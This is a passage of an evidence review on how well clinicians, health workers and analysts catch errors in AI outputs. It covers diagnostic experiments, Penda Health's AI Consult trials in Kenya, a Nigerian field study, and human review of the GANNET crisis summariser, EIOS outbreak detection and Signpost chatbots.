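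The table gives the share of correct answers by level of experience. For mammography, the middle column shows results when the suggestion was right, as Sánchez reports them. For otitis, it shows the participants' unaided results on the same three images that the AI later got wrong.

| Group | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammography: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
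| Mammography: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Otitis: medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Otitis: up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| Otitis: 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| Otitis: 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Experience clearly helped the radiologists, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The otitis study is less reassuring, because its most experienced doctors lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, slightly more than the students did, although the doctors started from a higher level.

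Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on cases in which a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. They divided the number of answers that changed to wrong by the number that stayed right, and treated a ratio above 1 as a sign that the AI was misleading people. The most experienced group scored 0.9, which means that these doctors abandoned about 47% of their correct diagnoses when the AI disagreed. Students scored 1.4 and abandoned about 58%. On any ordinary reading, doctors who give up nearly half of their correct answers have been misled, even if their ratio is below 1.

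In the eardrum study, review added more errors than it removed. The invented AI was wrong on 14% of images. Participants corrected 25% of its wrong outputs but got 17% of the images it had right wrong. That works out to an overall error rate of about 25%, compared with 36% for participants unaided and 14% for the AI alone. Participants did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better by copying it every time. The researchers chose the AI's accuracy themselves, and a real tool would have to deal with earwax and a struggling child, so this result doesn't make a case for removing doctors from ear examinations.

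Two smaller findings complicate the link between experience and resistance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 radiology residents, being further along in training appeared strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. With so few residents, the true effect could be far smaller, and the paper calls for larger studies. Sánchez also describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled sometimes as an AI's and sometimes as a human expert's. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Part of the problem may therefore be how doctors take advice from anyone, which a course about AI would not necessarily address.

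In all these experiments the tool made a wrong suggestion, but tools also make errors of omission, where they fail to flag a problem. Sánchez reports a 2026 study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. But the readers were specialists who read screening mammograms for a living, and the lack of a prompt seems to have made them less likely to find cancers they could otherwise see.

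### Warnings, explanations and citations

If training and professional experience are not enough, changes to the interface might help. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted a preprint of a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training, who again worked through six written cases with optional recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues.

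One cue was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. The other was a confidence rating for the particular case, with a traffic light. As Lahore University of Management Sciences set out in the trial's registration, three language models from different companies rated the recommendation, and their average decided the colour:

- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
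- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and even then the standard safety warnings stayed on the screen.

Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the improvement could be trivial or substantial. Because they received both cues together, it is unclear which one helped.

The abstract reports this as a single difference, without separate results for wrong and correct advice. Separate results matter because the cues' overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. As an invented example, suppose the cues led reviewers to catch 20 more of every 100 wrong outputs and to reject 5 more of every 100 correct ones. If half of 1,000 outputs were wrong, as in the trial, reviewers would make 75 fewer wrong decisions. If only 5% were wrong, they would catch 10 more errors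 but reject about 48 more correct outputs, so they would make more wrong decisions overall. Case-specific signals should avoid much of this harm by making reviewers suspicious mainly of doubtful cases, but only separate results could confirm that they do.

The traffic light may also miss errors that the models share. The researchers planted the errors in the test, and a language model may spot an inserted mistake more easily than one that it and its competitors would all make. If a disease is common in rural Pakistan but rare in the models' training data, a wrong diagnosis could get three confident ratings and a green light.

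Explanations have worked less well than warnings. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a systematically biased AI model, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not remove the resulting loss of accuracy. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and that it fell by 11.3 percentage points with biased predictions alone and by 9.1 when explanations were added, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them.

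Citations seem like a better aid because a reviewer can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. Any errors in the model's answers were its own. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

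In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive citations. Physicians already leaning towards the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously, or the errors with convincing citations may have been the harder ones. Still, a citation the tool selected is weak independent evidence. A clinician who reads only the extract on the screen will probably miss a contradicting paragraph that she could find by opening the guideline and searching it.

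### From doctors to other staff

These experiments mainly tested physicians and medical students, but nurses and community health workers do much of the work in aid and public health programmes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, but it does not give results by profession. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. If that pattern extends beyond doctors, a health worker with a few months of clinical training would be more likely than the physicians in Pakistan to accept a wrong recommendation. She may also know the family and the village, which could help her notice errors that a doctor reading the case on paper would miss. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

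Extending the results to eligibility scores is even harder. Hedman and colleagues established the correct diagnoses with a panel of three doctors, who reviewed each image alongside clinical data and middle-ear tests. To find out whether a caseworker notices a wrong poverty score, researchers would first have to learn how poor the household really is, which could mean a long interview at its home. They could instead plant an obvious error, such as recording a thatched roof as concrete, but that would test only whether the caseworker notices wrong data, not whether she notices when accurate data produce a wrong score.

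### What written cases leave out

The registration of the first Pakistan trial lists time constraints, fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives as factors that may worsen automation bias. The trial's physicians faced a time limit, but they worked through only six cases, and the trial did not compare rested doctors with tired ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* examined time pressure among people assessing pathology images. It measured automation bias at about 7% and found no increase under time pressure, although there were too few instances to rule one out. When the bias did occur, hurried participants seemed to move further towards the wrong output. A short experiment may therefore underestimate automation bias at the end of a night shift.

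The cases were on paper, so mistakes could not harm a patient. This could have made participants careless, in which case the experiments exaggerate how often reviewers miss AI errors. But participants also knew that someone was studying their decisions, and they probably read more carefully in a proctored session for a registered trial than they would read the fortieth alert of the day. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between medical students and radiologists.

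The patient's absence matters more, because it removes the best source of independent information. Hedman and colleagues paired every image with the same story about an 18-month-old boy with earache and a cold, and participants could not examine the child or test whether his eardrum moved. At a real clinic, a doctor who doubts the AI can look in the ear again. But written cases also supply the history, examination findings and initial laboratory results in advance, whereas a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis early in a real visit may never ask the question or order the test that would contradict it.

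There is some evidence that doctors in real clinics do not simply copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a computer classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. The notes also showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have caught them. Trials in working clinics, including the one in Kenya, involve real patients and time pressure, but researchers can hardly plant wrong advice that someone might act on.

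## What happens when health workers use AI advice with real patients?

In working clinics, health workers do not use much of the good advice AI tools give them, and they sometimes act on harmful advice. Real consultations have no planted errors to count, so researchers use the records to compare what the clinician first wrote, what the AI advised and what the clinician did next, and ask physicians to judge each step. Most of this evidence comes from Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most patients.

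### How AI Consult works

Since January 2025, AI Consult has run in the background of Penda's electronic medical record. A clinical officer types in the patient's complaint, notes on the history and examination, the tests she wants, a diagnosis and the medicines. When she leaves one of these fields, the software sends everything recorded so far, except the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model describe its clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

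Yellow advice appears as a bell that the officer may ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she changes or keeps her decision. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

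Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described one alert in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because it led Njeri to go back to the patient for evidence the model did not have. GPT-4o works only from the notes, so it can't take into account a symptom the officer leaves out.

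Njeri could also have ignored the box, but staff can't always do that. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google followed nurses in Thailand who photographed diabetic patients' eyes for an AI system that checked for disease. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the room was too bright. The nurse then had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if she could see nothing wrong in the photograph. The referral could mean a long trip and lost work for the patient. Google later changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at the rejected photographs first.

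### Penda's study with OpenAI

From late January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which paid for it and selected the 108 physicians who graded a sample of the records, but they did not know which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, which began in March, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Calculated from the study's figures, the treatment error rate was about 49% of visits with AI support and 57% without it, and the diagnostic error rate was about 29% with AI support and 35% without it. Care improved by the physicians' ratings, but they still found a meaningful treatment error in about half of the visits with AI support.

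The tool had achieved much less in February because clinicians were leaving most red alerts unresolved. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, a difference small enough to be chance. Penda tracked unresolved alerts with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the visit was still red. It also ran the model for clinicians without the tool, logging the alerts but not showing them. At first both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts made hardly any difference.

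Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, coaches contacted clinicians who seldom acted on it, and each clinician learned how her left-in-red rate ranked against her peers'. The AI group's rate fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed near 40%. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

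The left-in-red rate is a risky target for oversight, because a clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert raises her rate. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Switching to tablets might have cleared the alert but would have been worse for the patient. Among the tenth of clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose towards the end of the study. The study suggests they had disengaged, but the rate alone doesn't show whether they had or whether they disagreed for good reasons.

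Physicians' ratings of the same visits also show how much a clinician can read into each colour:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are clearly informative, but a third of the visits that ended green for treatment still contained a treatment error, so a clinician who assumes green means no error will miss many problems. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because pairs of physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

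The share of visits in which the model's first response was red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%. Penda and OpenAI interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Some of the fall may instead come from clinicians learning what to write to keep the screen green. That would be harmless if patients also got better care, but otherwise only the written records would improve.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One report concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because in those early weeks the pop-ups did not appear reliably and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. An organisation needs to know whether a warning reached its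 reviewer to tell whether the reviewer or the software failed.

Heeding the alerts lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it. The model returned an average of seven or eight responses per visit, and Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that pace, an officer would receive about 40 responses an hour, although officers don't need to read the green ones.

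### The randomised trial

Better notes justify the extra minutes only if patients benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

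The researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers to AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to check for treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which officers had AI Consult.

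Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the ratio is below 1, the adjusted result favours the AI group, although that group's raw failure rate was slightly higher. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

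Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but uneven numbers of patients at each clinic are the likeliest cause. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If failures were more common at the clinics where most of the AI group's patients went, for example because those patients were sicker, the tool would look worse than it was. An invented example shows how this can happen:

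| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Patients in the example did better with AI at both clinics, but the AI group did worse overall because most of its patients went to clinic B, where outcomes were worse. Differences between officers could have the same effect if those who happened to get the tool and see the most patients already had higher failure rates. The odds ratio is the better estimate because it adjusts for these differences, but it depends more on the statistical model than it would if each clinic had split its patients evenly between the two groups.

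The trial's estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public reported the odds ratio as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that the decrease was not statistically significant. A reader could easily conclude that fewer patients in the AI group had a failure, when slightly more did.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Unlike in the earlier study, officers got no extra incentives to use the tool. Penda's earlier rollout had also ended on 18 April, four days before the trial began, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Anything they learned from it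 would shrink the difference between the groups.

A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when officers had AI. The panel was grading what officers wrote, and the software lets them copy the model's suggestions into the record. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore goes a little too far in treating the result as evidence of better decisions. The trial found no difference between the groups in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

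### What clinicians did with red alerts

The trial's most direct evidence on oversight comes from 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated the AI's advice, and the researchers recorded whether the officer followed it and whether the panel thought the officer's decision was justified.

| Judgement | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
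| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 3.1% |
| Advice unsafe and inappropriate | 1.1% |
| Officer followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Officer's decision justified | 28.4% |
| Officer's decision not justified | 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was safe and about 4% was unsafe. These totals don't show whether officers rejected the unsafe advice, because the 232 outputs they rejected could include all 42 of the unsafe ones or none of them.

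The totals show under-reliance in at least 439 of the 1,000 cases. In these, an officer set aside some or all of a safe recommendation and the panel saw no good reason for it. At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions could have concerned neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 concerned safe advice. Officers fully followed only 195 outputs of any kind, so even if all 195 were among those 634 decisions, 439 remain.

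Officers left a lot of advice unused, even if the panel was sometimes too harsh. For example, an officer may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test but not written it down. The sample also contains only alerts, so it can't show what officers did when the model missed a problem and the screen stayed green.

### Harmful advice in the earlier version

Researchers did count how often clinicians followed harmful advice from the first version of AI Consult. That version, also built on GPT-4o, gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on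 it in 48.

Clinicians included 58% of the harmful advice in their final notes, at least in part. They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, which reduced or removed a risk in their original notes in 118 visits. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice, which is worrying because a reviewer is supposed to do the opposite.

However, the gap may partly come from how the study counted. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. The researchers later audited the cases that reviewers had flagged as major concerns and found that most involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. An officer who wrongly prescribes an antibiotic and then changes nothing seems to have adopted harmful advice if the AI endorsed the prescription, and has ignored good advice if the AI advised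 against it. So reluctance to edit a finished note could produce much of the gap. Some clinicians did act on new bad advice, including one who prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic because of it. Another overrode an unsafe recommendation and referred the patient correctly. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

The safety study also casts doubt on internal audits. Penda had found no unsafe responses in its own early audit of 100 visits. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of that size would be well under 1%. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or examined different kinds of response, and the safety study covered only the tool's longest form of feedback. An internal audit that finds no unsafe responses is weak evidence of safety until someone outside the organisation gets the same result.

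### Why clinicians ignored the tool

Staff accounts help explain why good advice went unused. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, gathered the views of 42 Penda staff, including 26 clinical officers, on the first version of the tool. Its use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Six said they saved it for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made.

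Both habits fail when a clinician is wrong and doesn't know it. A child's illness can look too simple to need a second opinion because the clinician has missed something. Obong’o and colleagues recommend against relying on clinicians to ask for help, and the second version runs its checks automatically, in line with that advice.

Clinicians also had good reasons to doubt the tool. It recommended medicines that were not available in Kenya and tests that small clinics seldom do, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The safety study recorded similar errors, such as treating a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although levels are normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. An officer who works there can easily spot these mistakes, but each one makes it easier to dismiss the next alert. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that a few badly adapted responses led clinicians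 to ignore many good ones.

Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but reviewers found 7.8% of responses potentially harmful over part of the same period. The two figures don't cover the same cases, because clinicians rated fewer than a third of responses. Still, user ratings like these can't replace a check of whether the advice was right.

### Community health workers

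Many of the people who deliver care in poor or remote areas have less training than clinical officers. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers. They report that language models' answers scored higher than clinicians' on every measure, and that the models also outscored clinicians in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. These scores don't measure what happens when a health worker uses the answers, and a field study from Nigeria had a less encouraging result.

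In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano. These workers hold a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care, and in understaffed public clinics they may be the main provider. Each of 660 patients saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then separately examined and treated the same patient, so the AI's advice could not affect anyone's care. Afterwards the physician compared the original and revised plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

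The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback helped. But the recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions further from the physician's as closer to them, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the ones that moved their plans closer.

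The researchers had trained the health workers to treat the AI's feedback as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. The workers rejected most of it, so they were hardly deferring to the AI. But they had no way to tell good advice from bad, and being told to be sceptical did not give them one. This is the clearest field evidence that a person can review every output, override most of them and still filter out few of the errors.

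In Nigeria, academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the AI-assisted plans, much as reviewers in Kenya preferred notes written with AI Consult. But the physicians who had examined the Nigerian patients saw little or no improvement, which is relevant to interpreting Penda's results. After the AI's feedback, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but they added tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative, with no significant increase in the number of illnesses detected.

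Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but not whether she missed something when she saw the patient. This probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of physicians. Missing information can't fully explain the tool's weak results, though. When Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded, its feedback improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

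The study's results probably look worse than results from routine community health work would. Health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so they were often planning care for people outside their usual remit. They also knew a physician would see every patient next, which may have made them less careful about which advice they accepted. A health worker alone in a village has more reason to consider each recommendation carefully, although nobody is there to correct her mistakes.

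## Can analysts catch errors in crisis reports, outbreak alerts and chatbot answers?

Analysts catch some errors in crisis reports, outbreak alerts and chatbot answers, but published accounts mostly describe errors that were caught, so they can't show how many were missed. A clinician who doubts an alert can re-examine the patient, but an analyst at headquarters can usually only compare a document with other documents. An outbreak analyst may never see an important article, and some chatbots send answers before any staff member has read them.

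### How a crisis summariser works

Crisis summarisers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes a summary from them. GANNET SituationHub, a tool from the humanitarian data organisation Data Friendly Space, works this way. In outline, the process has five steps:

1. People choose the sources, such as UN agencies and news sites.
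2. The software collects documents from those sources and labels each one, for example by country.
3. It retrieves the passages that match a topic, such as shelter in Myanmar.
4. The language model combines the passages into a draft with citations.
5. An analyst edits the draft and publishes it.

An analyst given only the draft can compare each sentence with the document it cites. This will expose numbers the model made up, but not false numbers it copied from a bad source or important reports the software failed to retrieve.

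In *Beyond the algorithm*, Data Friendly Space's own account of the tool, Mahanta and Johnson write that every source enters through human curation. The product page, *GANNET SituationHub*, advertises "thousands of trusted sources" and automated media scanning. Presumably people approve the outlets but don't read every document before the software uses it.

### Three errors in GANNET

After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, GANNET automatically collected media content that was government propaganda. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which compiles data for aid organisations there, flagged it during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff then excluded it. Mahanta and Johnson first write that staff kept the propaganda out of the analysis, but later write that it entered the output before anyone detected it. If the later account is right, an analyst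 in a hurry could have published the propaganda.

The propaganda had the wording and format of ordinary crisis updates, so a reviewer needed to know Myanmar's politics and media to recognise it. Checking the facts would have been much harder. The earthquake had damaged roads and communications, and the unit's staff used social media and news sites for their first damage maps, according to UNDP's *Hours after the Myanmar quake*. *When the ground shakes in a fractured state* (See, Opdyke and Banki, 2025) adds that Myanmar's governance problems made it hard to count the losses. Reviewers could therefore doubt a source without being able to establish what had happened in a particular town.

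The propaganda was removed by an edit. Mahanta and Johnson argue that filters must account for disinformation that imitates legitimate sources, but they do not describe a new filter, so an outside expert might still be needed to spot the next convincing piece of propaganda.

In another case from the Myanmar work, GANNET cited a UNICEF appeal document but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon. Mahanta and Johnson blame faults in how the software collected and labelled documents. They do not say who noticed the error, or whether that was before publication. Anyone who opened the cited document could have found the mismatch without knowing much about Myanmar. A reviewer who read only the draft might have missed it, because a figure for malnourished children in Cameroon can look plausible for Myanmar. Analysts refer such errors to the technical team. Correcting the draft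 is not enough, because a mislabelled document can cause the same error in the next report.

GANNET also consistently merged information from Gaza and the West Bank. Checking citations would probably not have revealed this, because every fact could match its source while the summary described neither place. Suppose 90% of families lack clean water in one area and 10% in another area of the same size. A report that half of families lack clean water would be correct for the two areas together but would mislead anyone deciding where to send water trucks. To catch the error, a reviewer had to know that Gaza faced an acute emergency and the West Bank had different problems. The team redesigned GANNET to report by governorate, an administrative district. Mahanta and Johnson do not say who noticed the problem, when they noticed it, or whether anyone corrected the earlier reports.

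Reviewers also changed text that was accurate. Early GANNET output on the Palestinian territories contained politically charged terms from its media sources, and staff edited the wording and adjusted the model's instructions. They also decided not to name certain organisations, to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that this reduces descriptive accuracy. It may well be the right choice for an aid agency, but readers of the finished report cannot tell what the reviewers left out.

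All of this evidence comes from the developer, and every example is an error that someone caught. Mahanta and Johnson do not report how many summaries the analysts reviewed, how many errors they found or how long detection took. We therefore cannot tell from these three cases whether the team misses almost no errors or dozens a month. Mahanta and Johnson name who noticed the error in only one case, and it was a specialist unit in Myanmar rather than the developer's own staff. A summariser for a country without such a unit would lack that protection, and an agency can also lose specialist knowledge when experienced staff leave.

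### How outbreak detection works

Health agencies look for early signs of epidemics in news and social media because laboratory counts can take weeks to arrive. The main international tool is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO leads. It gathers articles from about 15,000 public sources, sorts them into more than 600 categories such as diseases and symptoms, and identifies the places they mention, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*.

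The EIOS system gathered 80,000 articles a day in 2022, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022). No team can read that many, so users filter them by threat, place, source and language, as *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes. An analyst scans the articles that pass the filter, checks any alarming ones with official sources, and decides whether to report them.

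This review protects against false alarms much better than against missed outbreaks. If an article claims that cholera has reached a city, the analyst can read it and contact the health ministry. But if the first report of a strange fever appears on a local website that the filter excludes, she won't see it, however carefully she checks the articles on her screen.

### What the filters miss

Germany's national public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, tested how much its filter leaves out. For two weeks in July 2023, an officer screened the usual 56 sources while an evaluator screened more than 1,000. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, compared both sets with the 20 signals, or possible health threats, that the team reported in that time from all its sources:

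| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in two weeks | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured on the day of screening | 15 of 20 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Articles per signal captured | about 76 | about 2,200 |

At ten seconds per article, an analyst would need about 19 minutes a working day for the short list and nearly ten hours for the long one. Signals appeared in the long list a median of half a day sooner, but the short list was a sensible choice for a small team.

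The 75% is probably too high, though, because the team had reported all 20 signals itself. An outbreak that appeared in none of its sources would not be among them. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a different comparison might have given a lower figure. They also counted a signal as captured if an article about it passed the filter, even if the officer overlooked it, so the percentage measures only the filter's performance.

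The evaluation contains one hint that the team missed events. Between February and August 2023, a weekly teleconference of German health authorities discussed 27 of the team's signals and nine international signals from other sources. The officers may have missed those nine, or seen them and decided they did not matter to Germany.

A filter can also lose sources without anyone noticing. When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues checked the 56 sources in December 2023, 21 were inactive. EIOS had marked only five of them inactive, and the other 16 still appeared active but supplied no articles. An officer looking at an empty screen can't tell whether a country has no outbreak or its news feed has stopped working.

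A larger, older comparison had worse results. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2022) tested EIOS and a similar system, HealthMap, against laboratory records of seasonal influenza in 24 countries. Report counts from the two systems revealed 175 of 238 outbreaks (73.5%), but only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks of the start. In 15 countries, the average EIOS alert came after more than half the outbreak had passed.

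No analysts took part in that test. An algorithm looked for jumps in the number of reports, whereas a person might recognise an outbreak from a single article. Journalists may also write about seasonal flu later than they would about an unfamiliar disease, because it is less newsworthy. The results are still worrying for aid work, because HealthMap detected a smaller share of outbreaks in less developed countries. It also collected few reports in 12 countries, including Thailand, where it did not search for news in the official language.

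EIOS can give useful early warning when analysts are involved. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the country's disease control agency identified 425 events from 99,945 articles between June and October 2023. The agency found eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. A miss rate can't be calculated from these successes alone, because it also depends on how many events the Korean analysts found late or not at all.

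Analysts also have to check the system regularly. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, found that 88% of participating countries used EIOS within a year of training, but only 24% became frequent users. Where analysts check it only occasionally, even an article that passes the filter may go unread.

All these tests used data from 2023 or earlier. WHO has since launched EIOS 2.0, which adds more AI and now serves more than 110 countries, according to *Public health round-up*. The Borgen Project reports that the system can transcribe radio broadcasts and search by meaning as well as keyword. Radio could reveal outbreaks that no website mentions, but someone will have to screen the transcripts too. In 2022, the Joint Research Centre was experimenting with software that detects misinformation from its style and tone. That approach would probably struggle with propaganda like Myanmar's,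 which resembled real crisis updates in both style and tone.

### Signpost's chatbot pilots

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) runs Signpost, an information service that has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. Displaced people write in to ask, for example, where to find a shelter or how to renew a permit, and human moderators reply. In the early AI pilots, a language model drafted the answers and staff reviewed them before sharing.

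Signpost's tool also uses retrieval, and the model is instructed to answer only from Signpost's own articles and otherwise reply that it does not know. According to Newsday, local organisations vet the information to keep it up to date. A moderator can therefore compare the draft with a vetted article, which is a better reference than an analyst has when summarising news from a war. But if a clinic closed yesterday and the article has not been updated, the comparison will not reveal the error.

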